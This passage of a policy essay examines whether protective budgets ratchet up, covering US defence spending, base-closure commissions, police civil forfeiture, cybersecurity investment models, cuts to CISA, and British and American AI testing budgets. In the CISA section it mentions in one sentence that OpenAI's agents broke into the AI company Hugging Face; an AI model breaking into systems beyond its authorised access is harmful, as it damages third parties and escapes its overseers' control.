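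Higgs, a severe critic of the defence establishment, accuses it of exploiting its secret information, but he thinks the cuts after each war refute the idea that it gets whatever it wants. Secrecy cannot hide casualties or taxes, and he cites John Mueller's finding that support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time American casualties increased tenfold. Defence interests fought hard against the cuts of the 1970s but failed to stop them.

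No major war explains the next build-up. Real military purchases rose by two thirds between 1978 and 1987. In 1980 Americans who wanted more defence spending outnumbered those who wanted less by 47 percentage points, but by 1982 slightly more wanted less. Spending grew by another 30 per cent over the following five years. Public demand may have started the increase, but it can't explain why spending kept rising for so long.

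### The cut after the Cold War

The defence budget that Congress approved peaked in 1985 and had fallen by about a third in real terms by 1998. The number of people on active duty fell from about 2.2 million to 1.4 million. This is strong evidence against any theory that a protective budget can only grow, especially as the cuts began before the Soviet Union collapsed. Arms makers and the armed forces had as much reason as ever to resist the cuts.

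However, measured with the government's own index of defence prices, the cut only returned spending to roughly its level in the mid-1970s, when the United States still faced the Soviet Union. By 1998 it had no comparable rival. In Richardson's terms, y had almost vanished, but most of the spending remained. That money bought a force about a third smaller than in the mid-1970s, because each soldier cost more to equip and support. Some of it paid for commitments in Europe, Asia and the Persian Gulf that Congress might have chosen to keep anyway. The higher level of spending that dated from the Korean War therefore outlasted the rivalry that had justified it, but the figures do not show how much was waste.

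Public opinion may help explain why the cut did not go further. *The American Public's Defense Spending Preferences in the Post-Cold War Era* (Bartels, 1994) found that the end of the Cold War markedly changed the spending preferences of Americans who were well informed about politics, but hardly changed those of the least informed 60 per cent or so. Politicians who wanted to keep the old budget therefore had little to fear from most voters.

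Closing military bases was harder than cutting total military spending, because each base had a legislator to defend it. In 1977 Congress made closures so slow that the Pentagon closed hardly any major bases for the next decade. Starting in 1988, Congress delegated the choice to independent commissions. Under the version it adopted in 1990, the secretary of defense proposed a list of bases and a commission revised it. The president had to accept or reject the whole list, though he could send it back once for changes. If he accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution within 45 days rejecting all of them, so legislators could not save individual bases by amending the list.

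Suppose the list contained 30 bases, each in a different one of the 435 congressional districts and each costing $100 million a year. If Congress voted on the bases one at a time, closing one would save the average district about $230,000 a year in taxes, while the district that lost the base might lose most of the $100 million. Its representative would fight the closure hard, the others would care little, and the 30 could agree to protect one another's bases. In a single vote on the whole list, the other 405 districts would each save about $6.9 million a year and lose nothing. Even if the 30 won a majority against the list, the president could veto the resolution.

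The base-closure lists were the reverse of Niskanen's all-or-nothing offer, in which an agency gets its sponsor to buy more than it needs. Congress never rejected a list, and the commissions of 1988, 1991, 1993 and 1995 closed 97 major bases. A fifth commission, in 2005, was less successful because carrying out its recommendations cost about $35 billion instead of the expected $21 billion. In the 2010s the Pentagon repeatedly asked for another round because it would rather spend the money on weapons and training than on half-empty bases, but Congress refused. An agency asking to close its own facilities while its sponsor keeps them open is hard to reconcile with a theory that officials cause budget growth.

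### A trillion-dollar budget

Military spending rose again after 2001, mainly because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and passed its 1980s peak. Spending fell by about a quarter in real terms between 2010 and 2015, as the wars wound down and Congress capped the budget, but stayed above its 2001 level.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $1,072.7 billion, which it calls the largest annual sum for defence in American history in real terms, counting only discretionary spending (the part of the budget that Congress sets each year). It says this is just 3.22 per cent of national output, well below the Cold War average. It justifies the spending by citing China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as increasingly aligned adversaries. China's military growth and Russia's war in Ukraine make it hard to dismiss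 this threat as exaggerated, but a list of adversaries does not show how much more to spend.

The administration asked for much more, about $1.45 trillion, which would be 44 per cent above the 2026 total. According to Mondaq's *Defense Funding Update*, that would be a larger single-year rise than any in the Reagan build-up. The request included $350 billion of one-time money through a separate bill that could pass the Senate by a simple majority. Defense Daily's *House Appropriators Unveil $1.07 Trillion FY ‘27 Defense Bill* reported that Senator Mitch McConnell thought it "safe to conclude" that there would be no such bill. Congress can still refuse a very large request even when the president's party controls both houses.

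The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill would make a less conspicuous change that looks more like a ratchet. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, it would move nearly $69 billion that the administration had requested as one-time money into the regular budget. The committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027* says the aim is stable and predictable funding. There is a reasonable case for this, because much of the money is for missiles that the armed forces would buy over several years, and Congress must approve regular spending every year. But when Congress cannot agree on a new budget, it usually extends the old one, as it did for all of fiscal year 2025. If the bill becomes law, an extension of that budget would include the extra $69 billion.

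## Police forces that keep what they seize

Many American police departments can raise some of their money by seizing property, whereas the armed forces depend on Congress for theirs. Under civil forfeiture, police take cash, cars or even houses that they suspect are connected to crime. The government can then keep the property without convicting the owner, and in most states the police receive some or all of the proceeds.

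Forfeiture provides the clearest natural experiment on whether enforcers who can fund themselves act in their own interest. Thousands of police departments deal with similar crimes under state laws that let them keep anywhere from none to all of what they seize, and the federal government changed the rules for all of them in 1984. By contrast, nobody can observe what Congress would have spent on the Cold War under different budget rules.

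### How the police come to own a car

In a civil forfeiture, the government sues the property instead of its owner, so cases have names like *U.S. v. One 2003 Mercedes Benz CL500* (Makowsky, Stratmann and Tabarrok, *To Serve and Collect*, 2019). The government usually has to show only that the property is more likely than not connected with a crime, and the owner has no right to a court-appointed lawyer.

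*Does Forfeiture Work* (Kelly, 2021) describes how Detroit police took two cars in 2019 from Stephanie Wilson, a nursing student, without finding drugs or arresting her. She lost the first for good because she missed a 20-day deadline to contest the seizure. Getting the second back would have cost her $1,800, almost double its price, plus towing and storage. Michigan law gives all forfeiture proceeds to law enforcement. Kelly's publisher, the Institute for Justice, litigates against forfeiture and chose a sympathetic case, but nothing in it was unusual under the law.

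The procedure comes from maritime and customs law, where the owner of a pirate ship or a smuggled cargo was often out of reach. Congress extended it to the drug trade in the 1970s and 1980s. Until 1984, the proceeds of federal forfeitures went into the government's general fund. A law passed that year gave the proceeds to law enforcement agencies, and many states then passed similar laws. By early 2021, 44 states gave law enforcement a share.

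The 1984 law also created equitable sharing, through which local police can get money from forfeitures under federal law. They can join a federal agency in an investigation, or make a seizure on their own and ask a federal agency to "adopt" it. The federal government then gives them up to 80 per cent of the proceeds (90 per cent before 1990). A department that seizes $50,000 in a state that lets police keep nothing can still receive $40,000.

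Police departments seem to turn to federal forfeiture money when state law limits what they can seize or keep. *Civil Asset Forfeiture Laws and Equitable Sharing Activity by the Police* examined federal payments to nearly 600 local departments between 2000 and 2012, and found that departments collected more of this money in states whose own laws were stricter or gave police a smaller share of the proceeds. A few states have responded by limiting adoption, according to Freedom in the 50 States' *Asset Forfeiture*.

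Forfeiture brings in modest sums for most police departments and very large sums for a few. In five states with detailed records from the 1990s and early 2000s, police seized property worth about 6 per cent of what counties gave them. But in 2002 a police officer in Refugio, a small town in Texas, seized $2.8 million in cash during one highway stop, and the next year the department's forfeitures came to more than three times its annual budget. The police chief of Columbia, Missouri, called forfeiture money "kind of like pennies from heaven" and said his department spent it on things that would be nice to have but that it could not get in the budget. Niskanen's critics thought officials wanted this kind of discretionary money most.

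### Following the money

The 1984 law greatly increased what police could keep in California, Illinois and New York, where state law had let them keep nothing. It changed little in Florida, Georgia and Texas, where police could already keep everything they seized. *Civil Asset Forfeiture, Crime, and Police Incentives* (Kantor, Kitchens and Pawlowski, 2017) used this difference to estimate the incentive's effect, comparing changes in drug arrests at 187 police agencies from 1980 to 1992 according to whether the law gave them a new reward. Between 1988 and 1992, the new reward was associated with about 733 extra drug arrests a year per agency, a rise of about 37 per cent. Arrests for other crimes showed no clear change.

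Kantor and colleagues attribute the four-year delay to the time police needed to set up drug task forces. The delay also weakens the finding, because crack cocaine was spreading through American cities in the same years. If the epidemic was worse in New York and Los Angeles than in the comparison cities, drug arrests there might have risen anyway.

Road deaths rose by 18 to 23 per cent in the states with the new reward, relative to the others. Kantor and colleagues take this as a sign that police neglected traffic patrols as they spent more time on drugs. They had no data on patrols, so the evidence is only suggestive.

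Makowsky and colleagues examined whether police rely more on this kind of enforcement when local governments are short of money. Their data cover 31 million arrests by 4,874 departments in 36 states from 2002 to 2012. They tested whether a local budget deficit affected arrests differently in states where police could keep at least half of what they seized. A simple comparison of arrest rates would prove little, because states that let police keep forfeited property differ from the others in many ways. Their estimates imply the following changes in drug arrests when the deficit grows by 10 per cent of local government spending.

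| People arrested | Police keep little or nothing | Police keep at least half |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 12% fewer | about the same |
| Hispanic | 8% fewer | 1–2% more |
| White | 1% fewer | about the same |

The difference between the two columns is statistically significant for Black and Hispanic people but not for white people or for drug arrests overall. Makowsky and colleagues conclude that deficits increase drug arrests of Black and Hispanic people where police can keep the proceeds. The figures support a weaker claim, that these arrests fall during deficits where police cannot keep the proceeds but not where they can. Forfeiture seems to have protected this kind of policing from cuts more than it expanded it.

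This is still evidence that revenue influences what police do. Drunk-driving arrests followed the same pattern as drug arrests, and prostitution arrests did so for all three groups. Arrests of Black people for violent crimes, which rarely bring in money, did not follow it. Makowsky and colleagues suggest that street drug markets are easier to police than sales in private homes, and that police expect less political trouble from arrests in poor Black neighbourhoods than from arrests near a university. Their comparison depends heavily on five states, the only ones of the 36 where police kept little or nothing.

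Kelly also found that in Arizona, Hawaii, Iowa, Michigan and Minnesota, a one-percentage-point rise in unemployment went with an 11 to 12 per cent increase in forfeiture activity. He treats this as a sign that police were seeking revenue, but unemployment may also lead more people to sell drugs, which would give police more to seize.

### The county takes it back

A police department that raises its own money may not end up with more, because the local government can cut the department's regular budget. Under federal rules, equitable sharing money should add to police budgets, not replace them, but a county can always claim that it would have made the cut anyway.

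In *Finders Keepers* (2004), Baicker and Jacobson measured how counties in the 1990s changed their police allocation in the year after police seized more than usual, controlling for crime, unemployment and total county spending. Across 48 states, counties cut the allocation by an estimated $1.55 for each dollar that police seized through the federal programme. When Baicker and Jacobson also allowed each state its own trend in police spending, the estimated cut fell to 95 cents and was no longer statistically significant at the usual level. They had data on seizures under state law from only five states. There, the estimates were between 26 and 42 cents, and the true cut could easily have been zero.

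These estimates are too rough to show exactly how much counties took, because the federal figures covered districts that were often much larger than a county, and Baicker and Jacobson had to split them among counties by population. The evidence is clearer that counties took more when their deficits were larger. For each additional $100 of deficit per resident, they cut the police allocation by roughly another 70 cents per dollar seized. Most of the money seems to have gone to prisons and courts, or to welfare programmes when the county was in deficit.

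Police might seize more because they expect a budget cut, rather than face a cut because they seized more. Baicker and Jacobson tested this using mayoral elections, since cities tend to spend more on police in election years for reasons unrelated to crime. An extra dollar of police spending reduced seizures by only about six cents, so police seizing more in anticipation of cuts can explain little of the offset for federal seizures.

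*Finders keepers* (Baicker and Jacobson, 2007), the published version of the study, describes the offset as partial. A partial offset is more plausible than a complete one, because if a county took back every dollar its police seized, they would have no reason to seize anything and the county would soon have no seizure money to take back.

Police responded to what they could keep after counties took some of it back. In the working paper, where counties took back more than average, a more generous state law made almost no difference to drug arrests. Where counties took back less, letting police keep another 10 per cent of what they seized was associated with about 17 more drug arrests per 100,000 residents, or 4 per cent of the average. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on budgets because the state laws did not change during the period, so the comparison is between states. Baicker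 and Jacobson also repeat an account of New York City police in the 1980s who had orders to put roadblocks on the southbound lanes of a highway, where drug buyers carried cash, and not on the northbound lanes, where sellers carried drugs.

Forfeiture revenue can enlarge a police department's total budget, but it can also change what the police do without enlarging it. Suppose a county wants its police to have $10 million and expects them to raise $400,000 from forfeitures, so it gives them $9.6 million. If they meet the target, they have the same $10 million they would have had without forfeiture. If they investigate burglaries instead of looking for cash, they are $400,000 short, so they have to keep seizing property just to maintain their budget.

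The police still have an incentive to seize property here because the county subtracts a fixed sum set in advance. If it waited and subtracted whatever the police raised, they would have $10 million however much that was. Baicker and Jacobson report anecdotal evidence that officials in California anticipated forfeiture revenue in their budgets, and a regulator of AI companies that kept its fines could be treated the same way.

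Kantor and colleagues check total budgets more directly, because their figures include police spending from every source. In the states with the new reward, police spending was about 5 to 8 per cent higher in 1984 and 1985, relative to the others, but not clearly different afterwards. The later estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small increase, but the results give little support to the idea that forfeiture made police budgets grow year after year.

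Sometimes the sponsor wants the money more than the police do. A 2015 federal investigation of Ferguson, Missouri, quoted by Makowsky and colleagues, found that city officials routinely urged the police chief to raise more revenue through enforcement. In Niskanen's theory the agency exploits its sponsor, but in Ferguson the city, as sponsor, used the police to collect money from residents. Relying on police for revenue may also make them worse at their main job. Goldstein, Sances and You found in *Exploitative Revenues, Law Enforcement, and the Quality of Government Service* that police solve violent crimes at significantly lower rates in cities that get a larger share of their revenue from fees.

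### Does forfeiture reduce crime?

Police and prosecutors say that forfeiture deprives criminals of their profits and of the cars and houses they use to commit crimes, and that the proceeds pay for more policing. They also say that Congress and the states let agencies keep the proceeds precisely because they wanted police to concentrate on drugs, so a rise in drug arrests shows the law working as intended. In 2019 a prosecutor's office in Hawaii opposed a bill to remove this financial reward, warning that agencies would probably give forfeiture cases a lower priority and use their staff for other things. This is a fair prediction, but in making it the office conceded the critics' main point, since police should want to pursue forfeiture without a financial reward if it is the best way to fight crime.

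The best evidence in the police's favour comes from Kantor and colleagues. Using 591 counties with more than 50,000 people, they found that reported crime fell by about 17 per cent after 1984 where the federal law let police keep more than state law had. When they gave larger counties more weight, the fall was 10 per cent. Nearly all of the fall was in theft and burglary, as one might expect if thieves feared losing their gains. House prices also rose in these counties, which suggests that crime itself fell, and not just the reporting of it. The version published in 2021 repeats the 17 per cent figure.

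The 1984 law also increased sentences and made many other changes to federal criminal justice. Kantor and colleagues acknowledge that their method would attribute to forfeiture the effect of any other part of the law that affected the two groups of states differently. The timing is also a problem because crime fell before drug arrests began to rise in 1988, although fear of forfeiture might explain the early fall. The effect shrank in the 1990s, perhaps because criminals learned that the risk was lower than they had thought.

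Even if the whole fall in crime was real, the extra road deaths may have outweighed its benefit. Kantor and colleagues estimate at least 3.2 additional deaths a year in each affected county, which they value at $30.7 million. Crime fell by 2,691 offences a year in the average county, so preventing each offence would have to be worth about $11,000 to offset the deaths alone, and most of the offences were thefts. This break-even figure combines two uncertain estimates, but anyone who defends forfeiture with the study's crime figures ought to consider its road deaths too.

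In a study for the Institute for Justice, Kelly found no sign that departments with more forfeiture money solved more crimes or that drug use was lower in the places they policed. This does not directly contradict the earlier study, because forfeiture could discourage thieves without helping police catch them. But Kelly's finding is evidence against the claim that forfeiture money improves policing. Kelly also reports that the median cash forfeiture in 21 states averaged only $1,276, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that police mostly take money from major drug dealers.

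In 2015 New Mexico abolished civil forfeiture and stopped police from profiting from criminal forfeiture, which requires a conviction. Kelly summarises a study that then compared the state with Colorado and Texas and found no meaningful increase in crime and no fall in arrest rates. If forfeiture had still been keeping crime 17 per cent lower, abolishing it should have raised crime by about a fifth, which would have been hard to miss. The effect could have faded long before the change. The study is weaker evidence against a small benefit, because crime in New Mexico could easily differ from crime in its neighbours by a few per cent for other reasons.

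## Spending on cybersecurity

Unlike American police who spend what they seize from other people, a company that protects its own computers spends its own money. It also suffers at least part of the damage if the protection fails, so it has more reason than a legislature to spend the right amount. But to do that it has to know how much damage to expect and how much an extra pound spent on security would reduce it, and it seldom knows either.

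### How much should a firm spend?

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, set out the standard model. They consider a firm with something to protect, such as a list of customers. L is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks. The chance that an attack would succeed without further protection is v, so a firm that does nothing expects to lose vL. Spending z on security lowers the chance of success from v to S(z, v), and the firm should choose the z that gives the largest

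net benefit = [v − S(z, v)] × L − z

At that point the last pound spent reduces the expected loss by exactly a pound. In one of the simplest cases they studied,

S(z, v) = v ÷ (αz + 1)

where α measures how much protection a pound buys. If α is 0.00001 per pound, the first £100,000 halves the chance that an attack succeeds, but halving it again takes another £200,000. The best amount to spend is

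z* = (√(αvL) − 1) ÷ α

| Expected loss without extra security | Best spending | Share of expected loss | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100,000 | nothing | 0% | £100,000 |
| £400,000 | £100,000 | 25% | £200,000 |
| £1 million | £216,000 | 22% | £316,000 |
| £4 million | £532,000 | 13% | £632,000 |
| £10 million | £900,000 | 9% | £1 million |

A budget can therefore rise and fall with a threat without being proportional to it. If the expected loss rises from £1 million to £4 million, the firm should spend about two and a half times as much. If the loss then falls back to £1 million, a drop of 75 per cent, the firm should cut its budget by about 59 per cent. An outsider might suspect a ratchet because the budget fell by less than the threat, even though the firm had set both budgets correctly.

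In this case the best amount to spend never exceeds 25 per cent of the expected loss. For the two broad families of functions that Gordon and Loeb studied, it never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 per cent. This is a ceiling, not a recommended share, and it applies only to spending on top of the security a firm already has. Gordon and Loeb also excluded catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets, so the ceiling can't be used to show that a government spends too much on defending its power grid.

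In their second family of functions, the right budget can fall as information becomes more vulnerable. For example, if L is $400,000 and α is again 0.00001, the firm should spend nothing when an attack's chance of success is below about 10 per cent or above about 70 per cent. A plan to sell part of the business may leak from so many places that watching everyone costs more than it saves.

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37 per cent ceiling held for every function that met their conditions, and Willemson showed in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* that it doesn't. In one of his cases, the best spending approaches 50 per cent of the expected loss. When he dropped one technical condition, it came close to 100 per cent. His cases involve threats that enough money can remove almost completely. Suppose a firm expects to lose £1 million through an obsolete system,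 can replace it for £900,000, and removes the same amount of risk with each pound it spends on the replacement. Every pound then saves £1.11, so the firm should spend the whole £900,000. *SECAdvisor* (2023), which describes a tool for planning security budgets, reports a later proof that the ceiling holds for "log-convex" functions, in which each extra pound removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the pound before it.

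Gordon and Loeb's model also treats the number of attacks as fixed, although attackers choose their targets. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) added an attacker who weighs costs against gains, and found that a firm may do best to spend as much as the whole potential loss. Willemson also points out that there is no reason to think the model's functions describe any real defence. So a firm that spends more than 37 per cent of its expected loss is not necessarily wasting money. It is more useful to ask whether the last part of its budget prevents at least as much loss as it costs.

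### How large are the losses?

Many published estimates of the cost of cybercrime come from companies with something to sell. Dark Reading's *Massive Changes to Tech and Platforms, But Cybercrime?* mentions one firm's estimate of about $1 trillion for 2019 and another's of $6 trillion for 2021, or about $760 for every person on earth.

*Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012), by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson and colleagues, is the best-known attempt at an independent estimate. One of the researchers summarised its results as yearly costs per person (Clayton 2020). Tax and benefit fraud cost hundreds of dollars, and fraud that had moved online, such as bank fraud, cost tens of dollars. Crimes that exist only because of computers cost about 10 cents, while defence against cybercrime cost about $100.

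Losses this low relative to spending could mean that too much is spent on defence, or that the defences work. The comparison is still informative, because in the simple Gordon–Loeb case above a firm never spends more on extra security than it still expects to lose. The study's example of spam is more persuasive. The network of hijacked computers that sent about a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners around $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on preventing spam. Anderson and colleagues concluded that governments and firms should spend less on products such as antivirus software and more on catching the criminals. Their objection is therefore partly to how the money is spent, and police work against cybercrime may have been underfunded.

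The researchers repeated the exercise in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019). Smartphones had replaced PCs and many services had moved to the cloud, but the overall pattern was much the same, according to the researchers' post *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime* on Light Blue Touchpaper. By then, surveys in several countries had confirmed their earlier guess that about half of property crime was online. These figures are still old for judging today's budgets, because attackers have since made far more money from ransomware.

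Surveys are better at showing how many people have been victims than how much they lost. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), by Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, explains why. If a survey of 1,000 people is meant to represent 200 million adults, each respondent stands for 200,000 people. A single person who claims a $50,000 loss therefore adds $10 billion to the national total, whether or not the claim is true. Florêncio and Herley found that one or two answers could account for most of an estimate. The errors don't cancel out, because people can exaggerate a loss without limit but can't report one below zero.

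Even Gordon and Loeb opened their article with this kind of evidence. They cited a survey in which losses averaged over $2 million per organisation among those that gave a figure, though these may well have been the ones with large losses to report. They also cited a report by KPMG, which sells security advice, that found companies were giving security too little attention.

Sellers of security benefit from large estimates, but they don't have to invent them. A company can run several honest surveys and publicise the most alarming one, and journalists are more likely to repeat $6 trillion than a range with a long explanation. This can lead to self-serving growth, although a buyer has more protection than Niskanen's sponsor because it can refuse the product or go to a competitor. That protection is weaker if the buyer can't tell which products work. Buyers should discount sellers' global totals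 and look at their own records and those of similar firms, but they shouldn't ignore what sellers report, since sellers often see new attacks first.

### Reasons to spend too little

A firm that follows Gordon and Loeb's advice perfectly can still spend too little, because the model includes only the firm's own losses. Suppose a breach exposes a firm to an expected loss of £1 million and its customers to another £3 million. With the numbers used above, the firm should spend £216,000 if it counts only its own losses and £532,000 if it counts everyone's, so it will spend about 40 per cent of the right amount. A security company that persuaded the firm to double its budget would serve both its own interests and those of the firm's customers.

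Old software creates a similar problem within a firm. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, says in Khaleej Times' *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026) that organisations keep software for as long as possible because the risk of keeping it doesn't appear in their accounts until something goes wrong.

Managers also find it hard to get credit for attacks that didn't happen. Suppose a measure costs £500,000 a year and reduces the yearly chance of a £5 million breach from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. It saves an expected £750,000 a year, which is more than it costs. But a manager who cancels it saves £500,000 for certain and has an 80 per cent chance of getting through the year without a breach. The manager may also have received a bonus or changed jobs before a breach happens.

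The firm's head of security has the opposite incentive. Like the airport official who kept a useless measure, he takes the blame for a breach but doesn't pay for the protection. Gordon and Loeb mention this conflict between security chiefs and senior managers but leave it out of their model. Whether the security chief or the senior managers prevail probably depends on how recently the firm has been attacked.

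The evidence on budgets after a breach is poor. IBM, which sells security services, surveys organisations that have had a breach, and in 2025 it reported that 49 per cent of them planned to invest more in security as a result, down from 63 per cent a year earlier. The survey measures plans rather than spending and has no comparison group of firms without a breach. Even so, if fear alone set budgets, one would expect nearly all of these organisations to plan an increase. Some of the rest may be neglecting the danger, but some may be right not to react. A firm that correctly accepted a 5 per cent yearly risk should expect a breach about once every twenty years, so a single breach is only weak evidence that its estimate was wrong.

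### AI and the PHP flaws

AI has made some old estimates of risk obsolete. The PHP flaws that led governments and companies to take websites offline in October 2026 are the clearest public example. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026), the PHP Foundation had known about the underlying weakness since 2024 but had found no way to exploit or fix it. At the Foundation's request, researchers from Calif, a Californian security firm, began examining PHP with OpenAI's tools on July 30, and one of them found an exploitable flaw on August 11. The fix took developers two months because it required major changes to PHP's core.

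Human experts did part of this work, so it does not show that anyone with a chatbot could have done it. But in less than two weeks, a weakness that had seemed too complicated to matter became a way to take over a server. In Gordon and Loeb's terms, vulnerability (v) rose for every firm that used PHP, although none of them had changed anything.

Attackers tried to use the flaws as soon as they heard of them, so a lack of interest does not explain the lack of reported damage. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, which summarises reports by WIRED and the Guardian, says that Cloudflare, which protects websites, saw tens of thousands of attempts in the first 45 minutes and later millions. The PHP Foundation had seen no successful attack, though Amazon's security researchers said attackers were exploiting the flaw broadly. Cloudflare had switched on its protection about nine hours before the announcement,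 which probably helped. The number of attempts is less useful as a measure of the threat, because a few people could automate a million of them.

Daniel, the president of the Cyber Threat Alliance, an association of security companies, says that attackers have historically exploited only 5 or 6 per cent of known flaws and that he sees no sign of this share rising. If AI triples the number of flaws that people find and the share stays the same, attackers will exploit three times as many. They can also now exploit flaws in hours or days instead of months, which leaves firms less time to test a patch before installing it. Security companies may benefit from frightening customers, but a steady 5 or 6 per cent is unlikely to do that.

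A larger threat doesn't necessarily require a much larger budget, because AI also helps defenders. Suppose AI increases a firm's expected loss from £1 million to £4 million but also makes each pound of security four times as effective, so that α rises from 0.00001 to 0.00004. The best budget rises only from £216,000 to £291,000. If defensive tools improve less than attacks do, the firm will need a larger budget than this. Nobody has measured the two effects well enough to say how much budgets should have grown in 2026.

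Daniel also expects developers to use AI to find flaws in new software before they release it, so the surge in flaws may subside as old software disappears. If so, security budgets that rise to deal with the surge should later fall, and whether they do will be a better test of self-serving growth than the initial rise.

OpenAI stood to gain from the alarm. It announced the discovery in a press release and, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*, committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its own cybersecurity tools. Tom's Hardware adds that one could call the flaws effectively harmless until AI made them exploitable. An AI developer can therefore increase a danger and sell the protection against it. But outsiders could check this warning, unlike an estimate of $6 trillion. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, found both flaws independently, and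 PHP's maintainers fixed them.

### The cuts at CISA

The American government cut its main civilian cyber defence agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), while the threat from AI grew. CISA protects federal networks and warns utilities, hospitals and local governments about attacks. Its budget is public, but most figures for total cybersecurity spending come from market researchers, whose growth estimates Dark Reading called largely unsupported.

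The Trump administration first asked for a $495 million cut to CISA's budget for fiscal year 2026, but a House subcommittee agreed to only $134 million, MeriTalk reported. Congress settled on a budget of $2.6 billion, about $300 million less than before, according to Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026). The administration wanted to cut much further for 2027.

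| CISA's budget | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2025 | about 2.9 |
| Administration's request for 2026 | about 2.4 |
| Congress's agreement for 2026 | 2.6 |
| Administration's request for 2027 | about 2.2 |
| House bill for 2027, June 2026 | 2.4 |
| Senate proposal for 2027, November 2026 | 2.68 |

News reports differ on the size of the cut to CISA's budget requested for 2027. Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump's FY27 budget* (2026) puts it at $707 million, while MeriTalk's *CISA Budget Request Targets Partnerships, Cuts Nearly 900 Jobs* reports $386 million, citing the agency's own documents. Both cuts would leave CISA with about $2.2 billion, so the first may be measured against the 2025 budget and the second against the 2026 budget.

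The administration justified its proposed cut by accusing CISA of mission drift and something like self-serving growth, not by claiming that the threat had fallen. It said the agency had neglected critical systems for "censorship" and had shown "a focus on self-promotion". CISA had worked against false information about elections. But Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, replied that it was spending only $2 million on countering information operations as of 2023, and that Republicans in Congress had asked for the work. If his figure is right, the proposed cut was about 350 times that amount. The administration also wanted to remove programmes it considered duplicates, which is a reasonable aim, but its plan would have eliminated 120 of the 145 posts in the division that works with outside partners, including the companies that own much of the infrastructure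 CISA is supposed to help protect.

CISA lost nearly 1,000 employees, about a third of its staff, in the first half of 2025, according to ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise 'serious concerns'*. The cuts don't fit the idea that a security agency can use a growing danger to protect its budget. Trump had signed the law that established CISA in 2018, so this also isn't the usual case of a president attacking an agency that his opponents created.

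Congress partly resisted the cuts before the AI incidents of 2026. CyberScoop's *Hill Dems hammer GOP for $250M CISA budget cut* reported that House Republicans proposed $2.4 billion for CISA for 2027 in June, which Democrats called a cut of $250 million. The next month, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, Republicans began trying to restore the agency's money and staff, according to Raw Story's *GOP rushes to save election security agency gutted by Trump* (2026). In November, Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion, including more than $60 million for hiring and at least $5 million for AI-assisted security tests, MeriTalk reported. That would be $77 million more than in 2026 but about $200 million less than in 2025, before adjusting for inflation. None of these figures was law when Neenan's *Senate GOP Appropriators Would Provide $40 Million for ReConnect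 in 2027* (2026) reported that government funding would run out on December 11.

Legislators also proposed giving CISA more work. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes four bills, one of which would create a board within CISA to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. If CISA later becomes an agency for investigating AI accidents, the bill's sponsors will be at least as responsible for that change as CISA's own officials.

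A smaller budget could in principle buy better protection. Michael LoSapio, Trump's nominee to run CISA, told senators on November 19 that he didn't "necessarily believe more money means more security", according to MeriTalk's *Trump's CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts*. Gordon and Loeb would agree that the benefit of more spending depends on what the next dollar buys. But the administration had proposed its cuts without publishing a calculation of that benefit, and LoSapio said he would have to examine the agency's needs before saying whether its budget should rise or fall.

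Six days later the White House announced that CISA had hired more than 200 people for critical jobs, expected to hire over 400 more, and was no longer bound by hiring limits. MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* notes that the White House did not say how large the agency would be after the hiring. Even if nobody else leaves, about 600 new employees would not replace the nearly 1,000 who had left.

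## Government testing of AI in Britain and the United States

The American government's centre for testing AI models, founded in 2023, has a budget of about $10 million a year. That is less than 0.5% of the budget of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which still has $2.6 billion after its cuts. Britain founded a similar body the same year and spends about eight times as much on it as the United States spends on its centre.

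The British and American testing bodies are easier to compare than most protective bodies, because a handful of companies make nearly all frontier models and both countries have faced the same ones at the same time. A difference in the threat therefore can't explain much of the difference in their budgets. If anything, the United States has more to lose, since its economy is several times larger. The administration also says it wants the American centre to lead its own testing, including tests of Chinese models, so the centre's small budget doesn't seem to reflect a plan to use British results instead of repeating the tests.

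### A flat plan, then £120 million more

Britain's AI Security Institute grew out of a taskforce to which the government promised £100 million in 2023. That was start-up money rather than a yearly budget, so comparing it with later yearly figures can't show whether funding rose or fell. The government's multi-year departmental budgets, set in June 2025, included £240 million for the institute, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The science department, which the institute is part of, later published yearly figures of £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the four years to 2029/30 (DSIT 2025).

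If prices rise by 2 per cent a year, the institute's £60 million budget for 2029/30 will buy about 16 per cent less than its 2025/26 budget did. DSIT said the money was meant "to maintain current operations". Over the same period, however, it planned to raise the yearly budget of the country's main research funder by 13 per cent and to more than double that of ARIA, a newer research agency.

The flat budget is some evidence against the idea that officials can turn a frightening subject into a larger budget. It doesn't seem to track the threat either, since few people in 2025 expected AI to be no more dangerous in 2030. A flat budget could still be right if the cost of testing depends on how many models there are rather than how dangerous they are, or if AI makes the tests cheaper to run, but DSIT gave neither reason.

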